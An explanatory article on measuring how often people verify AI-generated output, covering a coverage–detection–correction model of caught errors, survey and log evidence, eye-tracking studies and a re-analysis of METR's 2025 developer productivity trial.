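# Measuring how much checkable AI output is actually checked

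## What it means for an AI output to be checked

AI systems make mistakes when they write code, summarise documents, draft reports and answer factual questions, but people can check whether much of this output is right. A programmer can run a test, and a lawyer can open the case that a memo cites. Researchers have studied how often people check, and how many errors get through when they don't, using surveys, product logs, code-review records, deliberately planted errors and audits of random samples.

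If an AI-drafted brief contains ten figures, each from a company's public filings, anyone can check them against the filings. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive a draft like this, for a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes after thirty-four minutes. The other reads it through, finds it convincing and finishes after six minutes, leaving two wrong figures in the brief.

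Both analysts had a *checkable* output, meaning that someone could establish whether it was correct with the means available, such as a test, a source or a recalculation. Only the first analyst turned it into a *checked* output, meaning that a person or a named automatic check tested its correctness before anyone used it. The difference is easy to overlook because people often give the possibility of checking as their reason for relying on AI advice.

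Anthropic publishes a set of reference AI agents for financial work, and its documentation describes their drafts as awaiting human sign-off. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* that the set includes no systematic way to compare individual claims with their sources, so reliability depends entirely on an analyst's review. In medicine, AI scribes similarly draft clinical notes from consultations, and the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 drafts from three commercial scribes, before any clinician had corrected them, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. Clinicians would have to catch these failures before signing.

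Making an AI output checkable doesn't help a reader unless someone checks it, and sometimes almost nobody does. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices making charts with conversational AI, reports three attempts to verify the data across 60 sessions. Skipping a check can be sensible if it would be more trouble than the errors it prevents, but judging that requires some idea of how many errors there are.

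### Coverage, detection and correction

Start with the error rate, *q*: the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. For a check to stop one of those errors, somebody has to look at that particular output, see what is wrong with it, and then fix it or refuse to use it. The chance that somebody checks it is coverage, *c*. Detection, *d*, is the chance that a check notices an error that is there. Correction, *r*, is the chance that a noticed error leads to a fix or a rejection. Multiplying the three gives the catch rate, *k*, which is the share of wrong outputs that someone stops or corrects before use:

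*k = c × d × r*

An error still present when someone uses the output is an escaped error. As a share of all outputs,

*escaped errors = q × (1 − k)*

Suppose a team takes in 1,000 AI outputs and 50 of them are wrong, so *q* is 5%. Coverage is 50%, detection 80% and correction 90%. The team checks 25 of the 50 wrong outputs, notices the error in 20 and corrects 18, so *k* is 36%. The other 32 errors, 3.2% of all outputs, escape. The team didn't check 25 of these, checked five but missed the error, and noticed two but didn't correct them.

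The team can use the breakdown to decide where to put its effort. If its reviewers noticed every error in the output they already look at, 27 or 28 errors would still escape, compared with 14 if they looked at everything with their present skill.

Each factor has to be measured only on the errors that reached that step. *d* is the detection rate among the wrong outputs that people checked, and *r* is the correction rate among the errors they noticed. A team that measures detection on its most careful reviewers but coverage on everybody will probably overestimate its catch rate.

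Real checks fail at different steps, and in an experiment by Lijo every failure was in coverage. An AI model reviewed AI-drafted briefs of nine figures and could look up the true figures one line at a time. In one condition, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the formula, 22.5% escaping out of 30% means a catch rate of 25%. Across the three versions of this test, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 escapes came from reviews that never looked at such a line. The experiment used only one model, and its instructions stated the price of a lookup, so the numbers don't carry over to people.

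People can carry out a check and still miss the error. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed 15 hospital teams treating a mannequin. Twenty-nine drug errors had been made before the nurses' double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the mistake and didn't see it. The study counted an error only if the drug reached the patient, which would leave out any error a nurse caught in time, so these figures don't show a detection rate of zero. But a log of completed double-checks would have recorded those 14 cases as checked. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the practice, makes the general point that a documented double-check need not have been independent or attentive.

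Correction is the step people are most likely to forget. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review in the American food-assistance programme, gives correction a separate rate. The AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and human reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. If either rate is cut to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with AI-only review. These percentages are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate that an equal drop in either rate has the same effect on the overall catch rate, though the two problems need very different remedies.

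### Coverage among the wrong outputs

In the formula, *c* is the share of *wrong* outputs that someone checks, whereas a log or a survey normally gives the share of *all* outputs that are checked. The two agree if people choose what to check at random, but often they don't. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of those who answered an open question about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know.

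Whether this habit helps depends on how suspicious the errors look. Some warning signs are very informative. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI verifier had accepted about 14,000 medical claims, and an expert then reviewed 100 of them. Where a second AI judge had disputed the claim, 27.3% were wrong. Among random ones it was 2.2%. The estimate for all the accepted claims was 3.2%. If the two groups together make up the whole, the disputed claims were only about 4% of the total but held around a third of the errors. Someone who checked just those would have an overall coverage of 4% and a *c* of about one third. (The expert found five errors in all, so these are rough figures.)

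*c* can also be lower than the share of all outputs that people check. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on questions about company filings. For each agent, between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims had digits and arithmetic that matched the source but described the wrong thing. One agent answered that the Point72 group held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive. The filing lists 256 shares for a single firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. A properly sourced number gives a reader little reason for suspicion, although such a small holding for a large investment group perhaps should have raised some. Kelley and colleagues worry that people who wait for a suspicious result may skip the outputs whose errors are hard to spot. Such people could check half of everything they receive and still have a *c* well below 50%.

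### Deciding what to count

The first step in measuring how much AI output is checked is to choose a unit, which might be a claim, a file, a pull request (a bundle of proposed code changes), a command that an AI agent proposes to run, or a whole document. The choice can greatly change the result. If each brief contains ten figures and an analyst opens the filing for only one of them, coverage is 100% counted by brief but 10% counted by figure.

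The error rate moves just as much. Luo and colleagues had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos and compared the 77,272 claims in them with official filings. The filings contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. Yet between 36.94% and 41.11% of the memos contained at least one such claim. A memo makes fifty or so claims, and the small risks add up. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a memo has at least one wrong claim is

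*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For the DeepSeek agent, with *p* at 1.17% and 48 claims per memo, the formula predicts that 43% of memos contain at least one error, close to the 40% that Luo and colleagues observed. For the Codex agent, with *p* at 1.77% and 63 claims, it predicts 68%, but the observed figure was only 37%. Codex's errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. Codex therefore had the highest error rate per claim of the four agents but the lowest share of memos with errors. The claim rate matters to someone who wants a single number from a memo, while someone who has to sign the whole memo should look at the memo rate.

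Errors need to be defined just as carefully. When Fox and colleagues varied what counted as a failure in a sample of their clinical notes, the share of notes with at least one verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

Kelley and colleagues' respondents described checking AI answers by searching the web, following the links the AI supplied, comparing several AI tools, and simply reading the answer through. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a check must have a known chance of exposing an error and the person performing it must be able to carry it out. Few everyday checks would meet that standard. For example, most people would say that an analyst who searches the filing for "256" and finds it has checked the output, but that search has no chance of catching the Point72 error.

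The effort put into a check also affects how many errors it catches. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted wrong figures when it could make one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Counting all of these as checks raises coverage and lowers the average detection rate, which is fine as long as both numbers use the same definition. But multiplying coverage based on a loose "yes, I check" from a survey by the detection rate from a careful test would overstate how many errors are caught.

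A count of checked outputs should include automatic checks, but report them separately and name each one. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI verifiers and a simple rule-based checker on 24 dossiers of evidence about computer networks, each altered to contain one visible defect. Both AI verifiers accepted all 24, while the rule-based checker rejected all 24. The researchers had written its rules for exactly the four kinds of defect in the test, so the perfect score is unsurprising, and there is no reason to expect it to catch a fifth kind. A dashboard that labelled each dossier "verified" once a check had run would show full coverage in either case, even though the AI verifiers caught none of the defects and the rules caught all of them.

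*Vibe Visualizing* warns that an AI evaluating its own work may repeat the reasoning that produced a mistake. Accountability is another reason to count human checks separately. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that self-verification addresses correctness but not accountability, which requires a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

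When an output goes through several checks, their detection rates don't simply add. Two rounds that each detect half the errors will together detect three quarters, provided the second doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a series of rounds can be combined into one overall detection rate, so the formula for *k* still works.

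Coverage also depends on the denominator. Suppose a coding tool makes 1,000 suggestions. The programmer dismisses 600 unread, accepts 400, and tests 200 of those before using them. Coverage is 20% of all suggestions but 50% of the accepted ones. For escaped errors, the second figure is usually the relevant one, because a dismissed suggestion can't do damage, and *q* must then be the error rate among accepted suggestions. Outputs with no right answer should normally be left out of the denominator. Luo and colleagues classed 19% of the Codex claims as outside factual verification. Leaving those out raises Codex's error rate from 1.77% to 2.18%.

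### What each method can reveal

None of the usual methods measures every term. A survey measures self-reported coverage. Planting known errors in the work measures detection, but only for the kinds of error planted, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends scoring false alarms as well as misses. In an audit, someone other than the original user thoroughly re-checks a random sample of outputs. Auditing both the raw AI drafts and the outputs as people used them gives the catch rate, *k*, without needing *c*, *d* or *r*. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and 3.2% of the used outputs are, *k* is 1 − 3.2/5, or 36%.

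| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Self-reported coverage, usually of all outputs | *q*, *d*, *r*, escaped errors |
| Observation of people at work | Overall coverage; also *c*, *d* and *r* if the observer knows which outputs are wrong | *q* and escaped errors, unless someone also audits the outputs |
| Acceptance, edit and approval logs | Traces of coverage, such as an opened source or a test run | *q*, *d*, escaped errors |
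| Code-review records | Coverage by recorded reviews; *r* for errors that reviewers wrote down | *q*, *d*, escaped errors |
| Planted errors | *d* and *r* for the planted kind; also *c*, if the errors sit unannounced in ordinary work | *q*, escaped natural errors |
| Audit of a random sample of accepted outputs | Escaped errors; also *q* and *k*, with a second audit of the raw drafts | *c*, *d* and *r* separately |

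## Asking people whether they check, and observing what they do

The easiest way to estimate coverage is to ask people whether they check. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, all of whom wrote code or managed people who did, and had used AI in their job in the past year.

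Sonar asked developers how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", not how often they check. Of those who responded, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed. The "somewhat agreed" group is hard to interpret, because a developer who skips the check on a trivial change once a month might honestly choose that answer, and so might one who checks half the time.

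Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits from a low figure for checking. In its summary of the survey, it also reports that users of its product SonarQube are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. Sonar's commercial interest is no reason to think the developers' answers are false, but Sonar chose which answers to count as always checking. From the same data, it could have reported that three in four developers agree that they always check.

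The 48% is also a share of developers, whereas coverage is a share of outputs. Suppose 48% of developers check all their AI-assisted code, and every developer produces the same amount of it. Coverage is then 53% if the other 52% check a tenth of theirs, 74% if they check half, and 95% if they check nine tenths. The survey result is consistent with all three figures.

Among the general public, far fewer people say "always". In a May 2025 survey, Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, asked people an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always" and 28% who said little more than "yes". Another 18% said "no". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), by Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, reports a survey that YouGov ran the same month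 of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. In that survey, 94.7% said they verify chatbot answers some of the time but not always, 3.9% said never, and 1.4% said always.

The share of people who say they "always" check is 1.4%, 13% or 48%, depending on the survey. Some of this variation reflects real differences in behavior, since programmers probably check code more than other people check recipes, and a commit is an obvious moment to do it. But that doesn't explain why the two surveys of the American public, taken in the same month, differ by a factor of nine.

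I suspect most of that factor comes from how the questions were worded, because Warren and colleagues asked how often people take each of seven steps, including looking up more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and talking to someone with expertise.

Researchers could classify someone who looks everything up but never talks to an expert as checking "always" or "sometimes", depending on how they combine the seven answers. Kelley and colleagues' respondents answered in their own words, and one wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", which means checking only sometimes.

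Agreement scales have a different weakness, because people tend to agree a little with most statements. Warren and colleagues' respondents averaged 3.41 out of 5 for the statement that they often double-check AI responses, but also 3.12 for the statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false. Neither average is much evidence of what respondents did on any particular occasion.

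The order of the questions probably also raises the amount of checking people report. Kelley and colleagues asked people how often AI makes mistakes, took them through five kinds of mistake, and then asked whether they check. Someone who has just said that AI gets facts wrong may feel awkward admitting that they never check.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used more careful wording in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents in August and September 2026, asking about the past month or their most recent typical month of work. Of these users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. The same person could truthfully give both answers, since "carefully" doesn't specify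 how much a reviewer has to understand.

Agents also run commands and open files, often after asking permission. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. A developer's answer about code is therefore a poor guide to how closely they review an agent's actions, and a question about "AI output" in general would combine the two.

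Researchers also have to establish that a person filled in the survey. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 only because they were completed too quickly, and all of these came from recruitment through social media and referrals. One answer they later removed began "A strong survey response would be:". Strict screening probably removed some honest people too, but without screening, a paid online survey about AI use may partly measure what AI systems write about checking.

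### What clicks show

Browsing records don't rely on people remembering what they did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

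Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and didn't represent its search traffic, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This objection is fair in principle, because a different mix of searches would give a different average. But the statement PPC Land quotes doesn't include a click rate from Google's own logs, which could resolve the dispute. Google also said that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and hadn't seen the drop in total traffic that the study suggested, but total traffic has little bearing on whether people open the sources of a summary.

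Pew's method may also have made the 1% too low or too high. Pew identified the sources each summary cited by rerunning the searches in April, by which time the summaries may have changed. It recorded at most three sources per summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more, so it would have missed clicks on a fourth. When a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which could have inflated the figure.

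More importantly, Pew Research Center classified only the next page that each person visited. Somebody who doubted a summary and tested it with a new search would count as continuing to search, while somebody who checked it against an ordinary result would be among the 8%. Many searches also don't need a check, because nothing depends on the answer.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates a reason to check by asking them to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The students clicked references most often with ChatGPT, at about 12%. They hovered over its references, which can bring up a preview, about 22% of the time.

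How low 12% is depends on whether it is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the students opened 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which would be a respectable amount of checking. If they opened a reference for 12% of the answers, they judged about seven in eight answers without opening any. Anyone who reports a click rate should say which denominator they used. The questions also matter. One was why leaves change colour in the fall, and a student who remembers some biology can judge that answer without a source.

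A larger experiment gives a good idea of how much checking can be missed by counting source clicks. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The study mainly tested whether people still trust a chatbot too much or too little when they can easily check its answers. Some participants got a chatbot with a warm, emoji-filled tone. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, but they agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

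Participants varied widely in how much they looked things up. Of the 199, 82 opened a source other than an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for one to five. On a typical question, about 55% of participants opened at least one such source.

Participants opened roughly 2,000 non-AI pages in total, but the chatbot had supplied the links to only about 1% of them, or some 20 pages. Even if each of those 20 clicks belonged to a different answer, a log of source clicks would have recorded checks on fewer than 2% of the 1,194 answers. Participants looked things up for more than half of the answers, but they used web search. The experiment put a "Web Search" button right under the chatbot, which must have contributed to their use of search. Source clicks are therefore better treated as a minimum for how much people check than as an estimate of it.

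The 55% isn't an estimate of everyday coverage either. Yazan and colleagues paid a small bonus for each correct answer, and the participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install it. Those who stayed may be unusually diligent, or unusually relaxed about tracking.

Unlike surveys, the experiment can show whether people check wrong outputs more than right ones. Yazan and colleagues detected no such difference, so *c* was about the same as overall coverage in this experiment. People did go to non-AI sources more when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which web sources conflict or mislead.

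### Asking and observing the same people

The 94.7% of people who say they sometimes verify and the 1% of visits with a click could both be right, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. If everyone opened a source for one answer in a hundred, they would all be checking sometimes, and the click rate would be 1%. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate.

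The surveys and the browsing data also cover different people doing different things. Warren and colleagues asked about chatbots, which people choose to consult, while Pew studied summaries that appear unrequested. Warren's respondents could count asking a friend as verifying, whereas only a click could count in Pew's data. The contrast is a reason to suspect a *self-report gap*, the difference between what people say they did and what researchers observed, but it can't show how big the gap is. Measuring it requires asking and observing the same people, using the same outputs.

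After the six questions, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers, and sorted the replies. In those replies, 33 people described always checking, 115 described checking under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking.

The researchers see these groups as consistent with the browsing records, since both suggest that checking depends on the person. The counts fit less well. Although 82 people looked up all six questions, only 33 said they always check, so people understated how much they had checked. Another 115 said they check conditionally, but only 54 had opened non-AI sources for some questions and not others. At least 61 of those 115 must therefore have looked up everything or nothing.

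Some of those 61 may have had checks with other AI tools in mind, which the count of non-AI pages leaves out. The question also asked how people decided, not how often they checked, so an answer that doesn't mention checking isn't a claim that the person never checked. Still, many people seem to have said they judged each answer on its merits when their behaviour hardly varied from one question to the next. A survey that asks people when they check will collect many descriptions like these, which don't match what people do.

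### Following people's eyes

Eye tracking can partly show how someone reads code or text that is already on the screen, which clicks can't. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files while a device recorded where they looked. Labels marked some passages as AI-generated, but humans had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in reading came from the label rather than the code.

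The researchers measured fixations and saccades. In a *fixation*, the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and the total time in fixations shows how long someone spent on a passage. A *saccade* is the jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

People spent longer on passages with the label, except on very short ones, where it made no real difference. The label added about five seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, a 60% increase, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. People's jumps across the code were about the same length with or without the label.

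In interviews afterwards, many participants said that they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that these participants spent more time but did not review more thoroughly. That seems a little harsh, because a reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace has arguably been more thorough and would show the same pattern. Participants may also have spent part of the extra time on the label itself, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen said they used the prompt in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched.

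Self-reports can understate checking as well as overstate it. Twenty of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed their approach, but they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. One test manager said they paid little attention to AI-labelled code unless they had time to spare, yet they spent more time looking at the labelled passages.

The study can't show whether anyone read the code well enough. The researchers put faults in it to make the task realistic but didn't count how many the participants found. There were also no tests to run, which matters because reviewers don't check only by reading. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers who believed a program had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to its tests.

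Eye trackers and click logs both miss some checking. A lawyer who knows a case well can check a citation to it from memory. An analyst can open a filing on a phone or ask a colleague. Two of the seven steps in Warren and colleagues' survey were talking to a friend, colleague or relative and talking to an expert, and neither would show up in a browser's history. Yazan and colleagues note that their participants could have avoided the extension by using a separate browser window.

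An employer's logs are also incomplete. In Sonar's survey, 52% of the developers who used ChatGPT for work did so through a personal account, so their employer may have no record of the output or of any check on it.

Observation can also make coverage look too high. A page may be open in a tab while the user is away from the screen. Yazan and colleagues' extension recorded which tab was active, but not what people read there. A long eye fixation might mean that the reviewer has spotted a bug or that they are thinking about something else.

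### How to measure a self-report gap

The aim is to collect both the user's account and the records of what they did with each output. The steps below would suit an organisation that keeps logs of its AI tools.

1. Pick one recent output for each person. The last one they used is a good choice, because people asked to pick an example will remember the one they worked hardest on. Send the questions at varying times of day, or the sample will consist of whatever people do on Friday afternoons.
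2. Name the output in the question. For example: "At 3.10 this afternoon you used an AI summary of the March contract. What, if anything, did you do to find out whether it was right before you used it?" This asks for an event that the person can remember, rather than an average that they have to make up.
3. Offer a list of actions after the open question: opened a source, ran a test, redid a calculation, asked someone, compared it with what I already knew, read it through, nothing. Put "nothing" on the list as an ordinary answer, and leave out words like "always", "carefully" and "properly".
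4. Decide which of these actions count as a check, and what trace each would leave, before looking at any answers. Otherwise it's easy to adjust the definition until the two sets of figures agree.
5. Match each answer to the log for that output.

It's better to ask many people about one output each than a few people about many. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 145 of the 199 participants did the same thing on all six questions, so the last five questions added little information about them. Ten answers from each of 20 people wouldn't be much more informative than one answer from each. Frequent questions also remind people to check, which changes the behaviour the survey is meant to measure.

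The organisation should tell people that it is keeping logs. This may make them more careful for a while, so it's sensible to wait a few weeks before starting the count.

Suppose an organisation does this for 200 outputs from 200 people, and gets these results:

| | Log shows a check | Log shows no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says they checked | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| User says they didn't | 10 | 50 | 60 |
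| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Reported coverage is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Observed coverage is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The self-report gap is the first minus the second:

*self-report gap = reported coverage − observed coverage = 70% − 45% = 25 percentage points*

Matching each answer to the log is worthwhile because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Here the answer doesn't match the log for 70 outputs (35%), which is more than the gap between the totals suggests. If 60 people had claimed checks that the log didn't record, and another 60 had forgotten checks that it did record, the gap would be zero even though most of the answers were inconsistent with the log.

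The next step is to go back to the 60 people who reported a check that the log doesn't show and ask how they did it. If 15 of them can produce some evidence, such as a page on their phone or a colleague who remembers the conversation, observed coverage rises to 105 out of 200, or 52.5%, and the gap shrinks to 17.5 points. Some of the remaining 45 may have checked from memory, which nobody can confirm, so true coverage is between 52.5% if none of them checked and 75% if they all did. The ten people who denied a check that the log does show should also be asked about it, since they may have opened the source for some other reason.

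If someone later audits the same 200 outputs and identifies the wrong ones, the organisation can repeat the calculation on those alone to get *c*, the coverage that determines how many errors go undetected. But at a 5% error rate only about ten of the outputs would be wrong, so a useful estimate would need a much larger sample.

An organisation that has measured a gap of 17.5 points can save money by running only the survey next year and subtracting that gap, but only if the wording, the people and the tools stay much the same. An organisation that has never measured its gap can't assume that people overstate their checking, since many of Yazan and colleagues' participants understated theirs.

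## What the 2025 developer trial shows about self-reports

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. A widely cited example is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

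Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025 but are now long out of date.

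The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers got the direction of AI's overall effect wrong, but they weren't bad judges of their work in general. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

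### One self-report that held up and one that didn't

The 19% figure is itself based on self-reports. METR asked the developers to time their own work on each task, counting only active minutes, both before and after a colleague reviewed the code. It would be odd to trust these times but cite the trial as proof that self-reports are worthless.

METR had a way to check them, because the developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the recordings instead of the reported times, they found a slowdown of 25%. The reported times for the same tasks gave 24%. This doesn't prove that each reported time was accurate, since a developer who added 10% to every task would leave the comparison unchanged. But it's good evidence that people weren't overstating their time only when they used AI. (They may have been more accurate than usual, because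 anyone unsure how long a task took could look at the length of the recording.)

The developers' reports of how long tasks took held up, but their estimates of AI's effect didn't. To report a task's time, they had to keep track of a couple of hours of work. To estimate AI's effect, they gave a single number for the whole study in an exit survey, entering 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. This meant comparing many tasks with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after each developer's last task.

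A question about whether someone checked a particular output is more like the first kind, because it is about what the person did. A statement like "I always check", which Sonar put to developers, is harder to answer because it covers many occasions, but it still doesn't require imagining a world without AI. But admitting to careless work is embarrassing, so people have a reason to overstate their checking that doesn't apply when they estimate their speed. The trial is a good reason to doubt people's summaries of how AI affects them, but it didn't measure how much they check, and people who misjudge their speed could still describe their checking accurately.

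But people sometimes misreport simple facts about their own behaviour. METR asked the developers how many hours they had used Cursor before the trial. Only one appeared to have used it for more than 50 hours by the end of the trial, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer told METR they had made a mistake and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including this second developer reduces the apparent speedup among experienced users to roughly zero.

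### What the trial recorded about checking

The exit survey also asked how the developers read the AI-generated code they used. They could answer that they typically read every line, skimmed it, or just checked whether its outputs were correct without reading it. Of the 16 developers, 12 said they typically read every line, and 9 said they usually made major changes to the code.

The question was about reading code, which isn't the same as checking it. A developer who ran thorough tests without reading the code would have to choose the answer that looks laziest, although those tests might catch more errors than a careful read. The question also covered only code the developers kept. According to Cursor's records for 13 of them, they accepted under 44% of what the AI generated, so a developer could truthfully report reading every line they kept while rejecting most of the output after a glance.

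METR also had people with programming experience watch 128 screen recordings of the developers at work and label each stretch of activity to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues excluded recordings with cheating, serious technical faults or a length that differed from the reported time by more than 20%. This left 84 hours of video in 74 recordings, 44 of which showed tasks where AI was allowed. In those 44, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

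Developers who spent only 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output could still have read every line, depending on how much code they kept for each task. The 74 recordings averaged 68 minutes, and 9% of that is about six minutes. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers spent about 40 seconds looking at a 25-line passage labelled as AI-generated. At that pace, a developer could read more than 200 lines in six minutes, or about 100 if half the time went on cleaning up. Becker and colleagues report the survey answers and the 9% together, but they don't match each developer's answer to that developer's recordings, as they would need to do to measure a self-report gap.

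The 9% is a poor measure of checking. It includes time spent fixing AI code, which is correction rather than checking, and leaves out time spent running tests, which METR labelled separately whether the code came from a person or an AI. The recordings also aren't typical, because METR's labellers started with the shortest ones and many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a colleague's review. Dropping recordings that disagreed with the reported times was sensible for studying how people spend their time, but a study of self-reports should keep them because it needs to measure those disagreements.

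The trial has one rough indicator of errors that got past the developers. Once a developer submitted code, a colleague usually reviewed it and might ask for changes. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* finds that these changes took an average of 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't, across the 230 tasks with recorded times. The difference could easily be due to chance, and reviewers ask for changes in style as well as corrections. Still, this measure is more informative than the developers' own verdict on quality, since they all said they typically submit only high-quality code.

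### One dataset, three slowdowns

METR published its data, and Lijo re-analysed it in October 2026. The same 246 tasks support a slowdown of 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on how the analyst averages them.

METR's 19% increase in task time is an average of proportional changes (a geometric mean). Comparing total times instead gives an increase of 24%, mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI. Suppose two tasks would each take 100 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 50 minutes and the other takes 200. The geometric mean shows no effect, because one task took half as long and the other twice as long. But the total rises from 200 minutes to 250, an increase of 25%.

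The 34% also compares total time, but it doesn't adjust for differences in task difficulty. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The table gives Lijo's 95% intervals, the ranges of true values compatible with each result at the usual 95% standard.

| What the analyst compares | Extra time with AI | 95% interval |
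|---|---|---|
| Proportional change, adjusted for difficulty | 19% | −0.2% to 42% |
| Total time, adjusted for difficulty | 24% | 0.4% to 53% |
| Total time, unadjusted | 34% | 9% to 64% |

METR's interval for the 19% slowdown is from 2% to 39%. Lijo's is wider because it makes more allowance for having only 16 developers, and it just includes zero. It's therefore possible, though not very likely, that AI made no difference to the developers' speed. But none of the intervals comes near the 20% time saving the developers believed they had got. So the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

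An average also can't show how often AI helped. Each task was done once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long any particular task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Similarly, a randomised trial of checking might show that a warning label raises coverage by ten points on average, but it couldn't identify the people who checked because of the label.

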